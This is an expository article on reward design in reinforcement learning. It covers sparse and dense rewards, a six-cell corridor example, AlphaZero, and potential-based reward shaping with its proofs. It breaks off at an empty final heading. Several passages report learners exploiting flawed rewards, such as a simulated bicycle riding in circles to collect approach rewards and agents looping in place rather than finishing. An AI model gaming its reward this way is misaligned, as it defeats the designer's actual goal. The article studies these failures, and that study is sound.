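# How Much of a Solution a Reward Function Can Contain: From Stating the Goal to Programming the Behaviour

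## Rewards, policies and the range from goal to instructions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward overall. A human designer writes the reward function, the rule that produces this number. The designer can reward success alone and leave the program to work out how to succeed, or can also reward particular moves along the way. At the extreme, the designer has more or less worked out the answer beforehand and uses the reward to pass it on. Researchers disagree about how much of the solution a reward should contain.

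### The basic terms

A corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, can illustrate the vocabulary. The learner starts in cell 0 and the goal is cell 5. On each step it moves one cell left or right, except that moving left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, or *episode*; every other step gives a reward of 0. Theorists often use toy worlds like this. The thesis *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a chain of left and right moves that gives a reward of 1 only at its far right end.

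The learner's current cell is the *state*, and the learner's *actions* are left and right. A state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next, and in the corridor the cell number is enough. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. "Always go right" and "toss a coin" are both policies.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. A reward that arrives on the kth step from now is multiplied by γ^(k−1), where γ is the *discount factor*. In the corridor γ is 0.9. A learner that walks straight to the goal arrives on its fifth step, so its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count. Sutton and Barto (2018) call such a learner myopic in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. Rewards far in the future count for more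 as γ approaches 1.

A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Under "always go right", cells 0 to 4 have the values 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With the same corridor and reward, cell 0 is worth only about 0.17 under "toss a coin". The *best policy* has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state, and its value function is usually called V*. Anyone who knows V* can act well by looking one step ahead. From cell 2, for example, right leads to a cell worth 0.9 and left to a cell worth 0.73. The learner does not know V* at the start, and most learning methods mainly estimate values.

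To estimate them it has to try things, including things that look unpromising, and this is *exploration*. The crudest way to explore the corridor is to toss a fair coin at every step. Let d_i be the average number of steps the walker needs to get from cell i to cell i+1 for the first time. From cell 0 half the tosses succeed, so d_0 = 2. From a later cell, one step always goes by. Half the time that step succeeds; the other half it lands the walker in cell i−1, from which it must first get back to i and then begin again. So

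d_i = 1 + ½(d_{i−1} + d_i), which simplifies to d_i = d_{i−1} + 2.

The five stretches take an average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, so the whole trip takes 30 on average, compared with 5 for a walker that knows the way. In a corridor that needs n moves, the coin-tosser takes n(n+1) steps on average.

### Sparse and dense rewards

A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere is *sparse* because on most steps it gives the learner no information about whether the step was good. A *dense* reward separates better steps from worse ones throughout the task. Experimenters use the terms in roughly this way. In *R^2E* (2026), a study of automated reward design, the sparse condition gives a reward only when the learner completes the task, while one of the dense conditions uses rewards written by hand by the researchers who created each test environment.

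Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define the density of a reward as the share of all possible transitions that give more than the base amount. The corridor has ten transitions, two from each of the five cells before the goal, and one of them gives more than the base amount, so the density is one tenth. It matters little whether the other rewards are zero, since a reward of −1 on every step is never zero but is the same for good and bad steps. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) accordingly describes a reward of −1 everywhere except at the goal as sparse.

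Density is a poor guide to difficulty, though. If every move left sent the learner back to cell 0, one transition in ten would still earn a reward, but the coin-tosser would need five rights in a row, which takes 62 steps on average. With a corridor of 20 moves, the average would be about two million steps, against 420 in the ordinary version. *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (2019) shows that the difficulty of finding a distant reward is bounded by the average time a random walk needs to visit every state. In an experiment, Molinghen and Lenaerts blocked up to four unrewarded moves in a small grid world. This raised the density from 3 in 101 to 3 in 97, but a random explorer found the exit less often.

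The learner's starting ability also matters, because a model that almost never succeeds will almost never receive a reward given only for success. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a video-generating model trained on puzzles with such a reward. Its success rate on mazes rose from 66.1 to 72.9 percent over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, it rose only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent.

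"Sparse" can also mean either that few actions are rewarded or that the reward comes only at the end of a long sequence of actions. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the two in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which a learner pursues a target through space. When only a small region around the target was rewarded, learning time grew exponentially with the learner's initial error and with the number of spatial dimensions, but not with the number of time steps. Delaying the reward until the end only added a phase in which the learner, already able to hit the target, straightened its path. The learner in this model commits to all its moves in advance, so the result doesn't settle what happens in tasks where it must react as it goes.

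### Five rewards for one corridor

The five rewards below are ordered from least to most by how much of the solution they contain. The corridor and γ are the same for all five.

The *goal reward* is the original one, 1 on reaching cell 5 and 0 otherwise. To write it, the designer only has to recognise success. Sutton and Barto's natural reward for chess is of this type, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

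The *step charge* is a reward of −1 for every step until the episode ends, which Sutton and Barto mention as a common choice for mazes. It does not change the best policy at γ = 0.9, because discounting already favours the short route. It would make a difference at γ = 1, because the goal reward would then be worth 1 however long the learner took to reach the goal.

The step charge also changes how the learner explores. *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) analyses a learner that keeps an estimate for each action in each state, starts every estimate at zero and always takes the action with the highest one. Under the step charge, an action's estimate falls below zero as soon as the learner tries it. Untried actions stay at zero, so the learner tries them first. It needs at most on the order of n³ steps to reach the goal in a problem with n states. In the corridor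 it arrives on step 15 even if it settles every tie by going left. With the goal reward and the same tie rule, it would never leave cell 0, because bumping into the wall would never change an estimate. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) adds that changing the initial estimates can also make the problem tractable, so a designer can get at least some of this benefit without changing the reward.

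With the *midpoint bonus*, the designer keeps the goal reward and adds 0.5 the first time the learner enters cell 3. This is a claim about the route, and it also brings the first reward closer, since the coin-tosser reaches cell 3 after 12 steps on average. The bonus is given only once because a bonus on every entry would make stepping in and out of cell 3 more rewarding than finishing. This enlarges the state, which must now record whether the learner has already collected the bonus. The timing of a bonus also matters a lot. Molinghen and Lenaerts gave teams of agents a bonus for crossing laser beams on the way to an exit, then delayed the bonus by up to four steps. Rewards were equally dense in every version, but the agents learned better the sooner the bonus followed the crossing.

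The *rightward bonus* is the goal reward plus 0.1 for each step to the right, so every step is now informative. Designers of real systems often similarly reward reduced distance to the goal, but *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* warns that such terms can pull the learner towards inferior strategies. Even in this corridor the bonus has to stay small, since above about 0.27 a step the learner would collect more reward by walking back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. The only thing to learn here is the direction of the goal, so a designer who can write the rightward bonus has already solved the problem.

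For the *matching reward*, the designer writes out the policy "in every cell, go right" and gives 1 for each action that agrees with it and 0 for each that does not. Reaching the goal earns no separate reward. Of the five rewards, this is the only one whose best policy never reaches the goal, although it looks like the safest. Walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561, or about 4.10, and ends the episode. A learner that walks to cell 4 and then alternates left and right for ever earns 1 on every second step, which brings its total to about 6.55.

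Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived the general condition. For a path of any length, looping yields a higher return than finishing once γ + γ² exceeds 1 (γ above about 0.618). This happens because rewards after the end of an episode count as zero by convention, so a learner that finishes gives up all later rewards. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, had described the same fault in imitation learning, where the rewards come from a classifier that learns to recognise an expert's actions. In their example, with two steps to the goal and γ = 0.99, the expert's route yields a higher return than a detour only if the reward for the first step is less than about 2 percent of the reward for the last. They calculated that with a fully trained classifier it would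 be about 63 percent.

Jena and colleagues propose penalising mismatches by as much as matches are rewarded. In the corridor, each step left then gives a reward of -1, which cancels the gain from stepping right again, so finishing becomes best. Penalising every action and giving no positive reward creates a different problem, because in a world with lava as well as a goal, touching the lava also stops the penalties.

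| Reward | Return for walking straight to the goal | Best policy at γ = 0.9 | Cells where the next reward alone favours going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0.66 | Always right | 4 |
| Step charge | −4.10 | Always right | None |
| Midpoint bonus | 1.06 | Always right | 2 (until collected) and 4 |
| Rightward bonus | 1.07 | Always right | All |
| Matching reward | 4.10 | Right to cell 4, then back and forth | All |

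A designer who writes the matching reward has already written the policy, "go right", and could run it directly. It would reach the goal in five steps on the first attempt, without exploration or a discount factor. Turning the instruction into a reward makes the learner search for something the designer already had, and the learner maximises total reward, which is not quite the same as following the instruction. It also gives up what Sutton and Barto count as a major advantage of reinforcement learning, that a designer can produce a reward without knowing the correct actions. A matching reward makes more sense when the designer can describe the right movement but cannot produce it. For example, someone may know the path a robot arm should follow but not the motor voltages that would move it that way.

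### Three meanings of hand-programming

"Hand-programming by reward" can mean three things. The reward can change which behaviour is best, so that the learner does something the bare goal would not have favoured. It can remove the need to explore or look ahead, because the designer has put into each step's reward the information the learner would otherwise have had to find. It can also exclude solutions the designer did not foresee.

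A reward can do one of these without the others, and which it does may depend on facts the designer doesn't have. In the corridor as described, the midpoint and rightward bonuses make the search easier and leave the best policy unchanged. But the corridor might also have a door in cell 1, unknown to the designer, that opens straight onto the goal. Under the goal reward, using the door earns 0.9 and the long walk earns 0.66, so a learner that finds the door will use it. The step charge also favours the door. Either bonus, however, makes the long walk the better choice. With the midpoint bonus, the walk earns 1.06 and the door 0.9. With the rightward bonus, the walk earns 1.07 and the door 1.00.

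## The view that reward should state only the goal

The best-known argument for keeping the solution out of the reward is in Section 3.2 of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018 edition). The section introduces the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that it makes sense to think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Since the learner will maximise whatever reward it gets, the reward has to reflect what the designer wants done, and it is "not the place to impart to the agent prior knowledge" about how to do it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded only for winning, not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board.

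Designers can still use what they know under this rule. According to a footnote, the initial policy (the behaviour the learner starts with) and the initial value function (the estimates it starts with) are better places for prior knowledge than the reward function.

### The case for leaving out the method

Sutton and Barto worry mainly that a learner will reach subgoals without reaching the goal. A chess program rewarded for captures might take pieces but lose the game. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and each capture 0.1 per point on the usual scale of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Without discounting, a program that captures 30 points' worth of pieces and then loses has a return of 2, while one that captures 6 points' worth and wins has a return of 1.6.

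Even if the designer shrank the bonus to 0.04 a point, the program could still give up winning chances to capture pieces. Each side starts with 39 points' worth of pieces, so capturing all of them would not make a loss worth more than a win. But a program rarely chooses between a certain win and a certain loss. The gap between winning and losing is 2 and a rook is worth 0.2, so the program would give up as much as 10 percentage points of its chance of winning to take one.

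The designer may also be wrong about the method, as in the corridor with the unknown door, where both bonuses made the longer route the best one. Or the designer may have no method. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that no scientist could find successful heuristics for the board game Go, so programs had to learn from records of past games or by playing against themselves. A designer who wanted to reward good intermediate moves in Go would not have known which ones to reward.

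The most ambitious argument for this view is that a learner rewarded only for the goal can find methods that nobody taught it. The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its reward was the same as in the textbook's chess example and came only at the end of the game.

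AlphaZero began with random play and learned entirely from games against itself. A neural network took in the board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure used these outputs to simulate possible continuations, and the program chose its moves based on this search. Training then shifted the network's estimates towards the actual result, a single number given at the end of each game, and its move probabilities towards those from the search. This let the program use the final result to guide its choice of every move.

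After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish judged positions by features that people had written by hand, such as king safety and pawn structure. It examined 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. During training, AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most common human openings for itself.

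This result shows that a reward for winning was enough in these games, but not that a richer reward would have done worse, because Stockfish differed from AlphaZero in almost every way, not just in how its designers had expressed the goal. Board games also suit this kind of reward unusually well. Every game ends with a result, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. In Go, one side wins even when both play at random, so the program has a win to learn from in its first game.

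The designers did give AlphaZero the exact rules, which let it simulate moves before making them, as well as a search procedure, an encoding of the board and an amount of random exploration scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game. None of this is advice about how to play well. They also used a great deal of computing power, including 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games.

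### The view beyond games

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to intelligence as a whole. They hypothesised that maximising reward is enough to produce abilities such as knowledge, learning and perception. In their example, a squirrel acts to maximise the food it eats. Achieving even this simple goal can require many skills in a complicated world.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, apply the view to systems trained on human data, especially language models. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an answer or a plan without seeing its results. A learner trained this way cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate, which limits its performance. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could be a rating from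 someone who has eaten the cake, rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe.

Their proposal also puts some judgement about method back into the reward. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn this request into a reward computed from heart rate, sleep and step count. But walking is a method of getting fit, and someone can take a lot of steps without becoming much fitter. Silver and Sutton would use the user's feedback to correct the reward over time, and they concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

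Both have since co-founded companies to pursue the idea. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Sutton's company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", according to the introduction to *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Sutton and co-founder Khurram Javed. Physics World reported that Silver told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that providing the knowledge humans already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. These statements go further than the textbook, which allows designers to put their knowledge into the starting policy.

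### Two robots in the textbook

Some of the textbook's examples are hard to reconcile with the rule. Just before the chess example, Sutton and Barto mention researchers who taught a robot to walk by rewarding it at each time step in proportion to its forward motion. They also describe a robot arm that gets a reward of 1 for each object it picks up and puts down elsewhere, and the designer can add a small penalty at each time step for jerky movement.

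The walking robot's reward is dense, but it can still state only the goal. If the designer wants the robot to cover distance, rewarding forward motion at every step gives the same total as a single reward for distance at the end, provided there is no discounting. The reward also leaves the gait open, because the robot gets as much for hopping or crawling a given distance as for walking it. If the designer wants the robot to reach a particular door, however, rewarding forward motion is a guess about the route, and the guess is wrong if the robot has to go around a wall.

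The penalty for jerkiness can also be either goal or method. A designer may want smooth movement as part of the goal, perhaps because jolts damage the objects. Or the designer may believe that a smooth arm drops fewer things, in which case the penalty is advice about how to reach the goal. Nobody can tell which from the reward alone, because the formula is the same in both cases. If the designer would be disappointed by an arm that placed every object perfectly but moved jerkily, then smoothness is part of the goal. In chess, capturing pieces is clearly only a method, because a player who wins with few captures has still fully achieved the goal.

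Part of the difficulty is that "goal" has two meanings. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that researchers use the word both for maximising return and for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon. In the first sense, everything in the reward is part of the goal by definition, so no designer could break Sutton and Barto's rule, and it constrains designers only if "goal" is meant in the second sense.

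A designer can also leave out too much. One of the book's exercises describes a robot that gets a reward of 1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and shows no improvement. This is the corridor's goal reward at γ = 1. The total reward for escaping is the same however long the robot takes, so a designer who wanted a fast escape has left out part of the goal.

### When the learner never reaches the goal

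The main objection to goal-only rewards is that the learner may never reach the goal and so have nothing to learn from. Sutton and Barto acknowledge this and cite the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who called it the "plateau problem" in 1961. They also say that success depends on how well the reward measures progress towards the goal, which is hard to reconcile with their advice on chess.

Their book also contains a clear case of the problem. Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising air, in episodes of two and a half minutes with one decision a second. At first they rewarded the glider at the end of each episode for the height it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. The glider failed to learn. It learned best when the reward at each step combined the vertical speed of the surrounding air with its vertical acceleration, and training then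 took a few hundred episodes. The speed term is close to the goal, since rising air lifts a glider. The acceleration term is more of a hint, because it is positive when the glider flies into stronger lift.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the designer can help the learner in other ways, such as starting with an easier task. The psychologist B. F. Skinner trained animals by *shaping*: the trainer first rewards something the animal already does fairly often, then gradually raises the requirement. Sutton and Barto recommend the same for machines. The designer changes the reward or the task in stages until the learner faces the original problem with the original reward. This differs from adding a permanent shaping reward.

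Changing where the learner starts can greatly reduce the number of steps it needs. In the 20-move corridor where every move left sends the learner back to cell 0, a learner that chooses its moves by coin toss takes about two million steps to reach the goal. The designer could instead start the learner one move from the goal, restart it from the same cell whenever it goes left, and move the starting point back one cell each time the learner masters a move. If one success is enough to learn a move, each cell takes two tosses on average. The whole corridor then takes about 230 steps, made up of 40 tosses and 190 moves that the learner already knows. The only reward is still the 1 at the goal.

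Another reply is to give the learner a better start. Sutton and Barto show how to do this for an estimated value function:

v̂(s) = w·x(s) + v₀(s)

Here v₀ is the designer's guess at V*, x(s) is a list of numbers describing the state s, and w is a list of weights. The weights start at zero, so the estimate begins as the designer's guess, and learning adds corrections to it. Sutton and Barto caution that starting from a guess does not always speed up learning. A designer can also start the learner with a policy that imitates an expert.

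Pretraining does something similar on a much larger scale. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, first learned from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. Silver and Sutton recount that it then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning with a system that checks proofs. They also observe that human data has made language models less reliant on exploration. A model that already succeeds occasionally can learn from a reward for success alone, whereas the video model that could hardly ever solve FlowFree gained almost nothing from such a reward.

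### Moving the designer's knowledge

A sceptic can object that these remedies still rely on the designer's knowledge and only put it somewhere other than the reward. In the corridor this is true. The designer has to know the route to shift the starting point back cell by cell. Initial values set to V* contain the entire solution, because the learner then only has to look one step ahead to find the best action. Setting those values takes as much knowledge as adding the rightward bonus and helps the learner as much.

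The difference appears when the designer's knowledge is wrong. Suppose again that cell 1 has a door to the goal that the designer overlooked. The initial estimates are 0.73 for going right from cell 1 and 0 for using the door. With the goal reward, using the door earns 1. If each try moves the estimate halfway towards the reward received, the estimate for the door rises to 0.5 and then to 0.75, so the learner prefers the door after two tries. With the rightward bonus, the learner still ends up taking the long walk however often it tries the door, because the reward makes the walk worth more.

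Putting knowledge where experience can correct it is an advantage, but the correction is not automatic. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value would never try the door. Silver and Sutton have a similar concern that a model trained to imitate human reasoning may inherit mistaken assumptions, which it needs contact with the world to overturn. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, for example, might have explained physical events in terms of spirits. The boundary between reward and initial values is also less sharp than the textbook's rule suggests, since one restricted kind of added reward affects some learners in the same way as a change in their initial values.

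With pretraining, much of the knowledge doesn't come from the designer. AlphaProof drew on proofs that mathematicians had written without its later problems in mind. The same proofs help with many problems, whereas a designer has to write new bonuses for each task. AlphaZero comes closest to removing the need for such knowledge, because self-play produced gradually stronger opponents without anyone having to know how to play well. The designer of a glider can't use self-play, however, because a glider has no opponent.

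### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Whether a reward can express every goal is a separate dispute. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (full sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

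Four of the axioms come from classical utility theory. The preferences must rank every pair of options, counting indifference as a ranking (completeness), and must not form a cycle (transitivity). Mixing two options with the same third option must not change which is preferred (independence). For any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good (continuity). Under the fifth axiom, which concerns time, adding the same step to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a number from 0 to 1. This number is the discount factor for that step.

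Some reasonable goals violate these axioms. A designer may want to maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another above a limit. An option that breaks the limit on its own can satisfy it when mixed with a safer option. The designer's preference may then reverse, which violates independence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that completeness excludes goals involving values that some philosophers consider incomparable, such as happiness and justice. They want researchers to recognise the hypothesis's limits and be open to other ways of describing goals, but they do not reject it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to *Reward is enough*, argues more directly against reducing everything to a single number.

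A designer can accept the reward hypothesis and still write the whole solution into the reward, so the hypothesis is not a reason to leave out the method. The histories that Bowling and colleagues consider include the learner's actions, so a preference for smooth movement counts as a goal just as much as a preference for a correctly placed object. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if the goal is a particular policy, the reward hypothesis is trivially true, because the designer can reward matches with that policy and penalize mismatches by the same amount.

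## The view that guidance is acceptable if the best behaviour stays the same

Sutton and Barto want to keep advice about how to reach the goal out of the reward, because a learner may follow the advice and still miss the goal. On a more permissive view, any added reward is acceptable if it leaves the best policy unchanged. This view rests on a 1999 theorem that identifies a kind of added reward with this property. An example involving a bicycle shows why designers wanted such a reward.

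### The bicycle and the corridor

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Balancing alone needed little guidance. Randløv's Danish magazine article *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (1998) describes a program that controlled the handlebars and the rider's lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and it learned to stay upright after about 500 attempts on average.

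To teach the program to ride the bicycle to the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point. The program earned reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, quotes their explanation that such behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

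The rightward bonus can cause the same fault in the corridor. Let b be the bonus for each step right, with no charge for a step left. From cell 4, the learner can finish immediately for a return of 1 + b. It can also step left and right for ever, which earns b on every second step:

0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.74b

Looping is better than finishing when 4.74b is greater than 1 + b, which gives the limit of about 0.27 on the rightward bonus b. With a bonus of 0.3, for example, looping is worth 1.42 and finishing 1.30.

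Without discounting, a larger reward at the goal cannot stop a learner from earning more by moving back and forth. Klassen's slides show a chain of states with a reward of −1 per step, 100 at the goal and a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. One step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1, so a learner that repeats them enough times will collect more than any fixed reward at the goal. If each step back also carried a penalty of 3, the same loop would lose 2.

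### The theorem and its proof

Potential-based shaping applies this kind of charge systematically. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. For each move from s to the next state s′, the learner gets an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a task's reward does not change which policies are best. Here s and s′ are the current and next states, Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and γ is the task's discount factor. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

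To see why it holds, take any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second term contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The second term also contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which cancels against the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends survive:

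γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the sequence never ends, the first part vanishes as γ^T shrinks towards zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within a fixed range. If the sequence does end, the designer can remove the first part by setting the potential of the final state to zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀). The learner doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount. The differences between policies stay the same, so shaping also preserves nearly-best policies and the advantage of each action, as the course notes point out.

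In the corridor, suppose the designer sets Φ to 0.3 times the cell number in cells 0 to 4, and to 0 at the goal. The shaping rewards for walking straight from cell 0 to the goal are 0.27, 0.24, 0.21, 0.18 and −1.2. After discounting, they add up to −Φ(0), which is 0, so the total discounted reward for the walk is still 0.66, as it was under the goal reward alone. Walking back and forth for ever from cell 0 gives a total of 0. In cell 4, the learner gets a negative reward for stepping to the goal, 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, but never finishing is worse, because the discounted total from there is −1.2.

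Unlike the midpoint and rightward bonuses, the potential also leaves the door in cell 1, which the designer overlooked, as the best route. Going right once and then through the door earns 0.27 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.90, compared with 0.66 for the long walk.

### The converse

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy unless the designer knows something more about the task. Suppose an added reward gives 0.2 more for one route than for another of the same length between the same two states. In some task the second route will be better by 0.1, and the added reward will reverse the choice there. An added reward is safe in every task only if it gives the same total for all such routes, as potential-based shaping does.

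The converse still allows a bonus that is not potential-based to be harmless in some tasks. A rightward bonus of 0.1, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged in the corridor as the designer pictured it, and changes it only if there is a door. A designer who knows the task completely can therefore choose from a wider range of bonuses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

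Most designers know something about the task but not everything. The 1999 proof assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other, even between distant cells of a maze. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved the converse under weaker assumptions. For example, if a designer knows that the learner can move only between neighbouring cells of a grid, but not where the walls are, potential-based shaping is still the only added reward that is safe in every possible layout. Their proof requires that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

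### Potentials at the end of an episode

The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that a learner can otherwise come to prefer the wrong end state. In its example, the learner starts from a state with potential 0 and can move to either of two end states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000; the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first move is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

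Setting the last *potential* to zero solves this. It would not be enough to set the last shaping reward to zero, because the designer could have put the same misleading difference into the potentials one step earlier. If the potential has been rising, a last potential of zero makes the final step cancel everything the learner has gained from the rise, which is why the corridor has a reward of −1.2 for entering the goal. Grześ applies the rule to any state in which an episode stops, including one where the learner runs out of time. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it.

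### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, or have a program estimate it from the learner's experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if each state's potential is the one in force when the learner arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times of arrival in s and s′. The sum still telescopes because the amount added on arrival in a state equals the amount subtracted on departure. Suppose instead that the learner enters cell 3 when its potential is 0.9, and the program lowers this to 0.2 before calculating the reward for leaving. The learner then keeps a gain of 0.7, before discounting. As long as the two amounts match, the potential does not have to settle. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with random potentials that kept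 changing throughout training.

When potentials depend on actions as well as states, it is easy to change the best policy by mistake. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that learns such a potential from arbitrary advice, such as "+1 for moving right or down" in a grid. They believed that it preserved the best policy as long as the potential started at zero. In 2020 Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that it does not. A potential that depends on the action shifts the value of each action by a different amount, so it can change their order unless the learner corrects for the shift when it chooses. The 2020 team derived a correction, but in their experiments the corrected method no longer learned faster from good advice. They proposed instead leaving the reward alone and biasing the learner's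 choices towards the advice at first, then gradually reducing the bias to zero.

Later methods change their rewards during training in many other ways. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of these methods and concludes that researchers still do not understand how the speed of reward changes affects the stability of learning.

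### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

Shaping with a fixed potential is closely related to Sutton and Barto's own recommendation to put prior knowledge into the learner's starting estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this for Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, Q-learning moves this estimate a fraction of the way toward the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

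Wiewiora compares two learners. One gets shaping rewards. The other gets none, but its estimate for every action in state s starts out higher by Φ(s). If both have the same experience, the gaps they find are:

With shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Without shaping: r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Here r is the task reward, Q is the shaped learner's estimates, and "max" is the highest estimate among the actions in s′. Since Φ(s′) is the same for all of those actions, it can be moved outside the maximum, which makes the two lines equal. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount at every step, so the estimates always differ by Φ(s).

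In the corridor where Φ rises by 0.3 per cell, suppose each learner moves from cell 2 to cell 3 for the first time and updates its estimate halfway towards its target. The shaped learner starts at 0 and gets a reward of 0.21, so its estimate rises to 0.105. The other learner starts at 0.6 and has a target of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its estimate rises to 0.705. Both estimates have risen by 0.105.

The learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, because adding Φ(s) to every estimate does not change the differences between them. The usual rules work this way, such as taking the action with the highest estimate, either always or with an occasional random move. Wiewiora concludes that setting the starting estimates is simpler than adding shaping rewards where a designer can list the states. Shaping may still be useful where states vary continuously,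 since a designer can use any function of the state as a potential.

The equivalence explains why the potential still works despite the unknown door, since the potential is a starting guess that experience can overrule. Devlin and Kudenko proved that the equivalence fails for potentials that change over time, because a starting estimate cannot include later changes. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict and cites a 2022 result by Gupta and colleagues that some forms of shaping provably speed up learners that build a model of their environment.

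### What the guarantee leaves out

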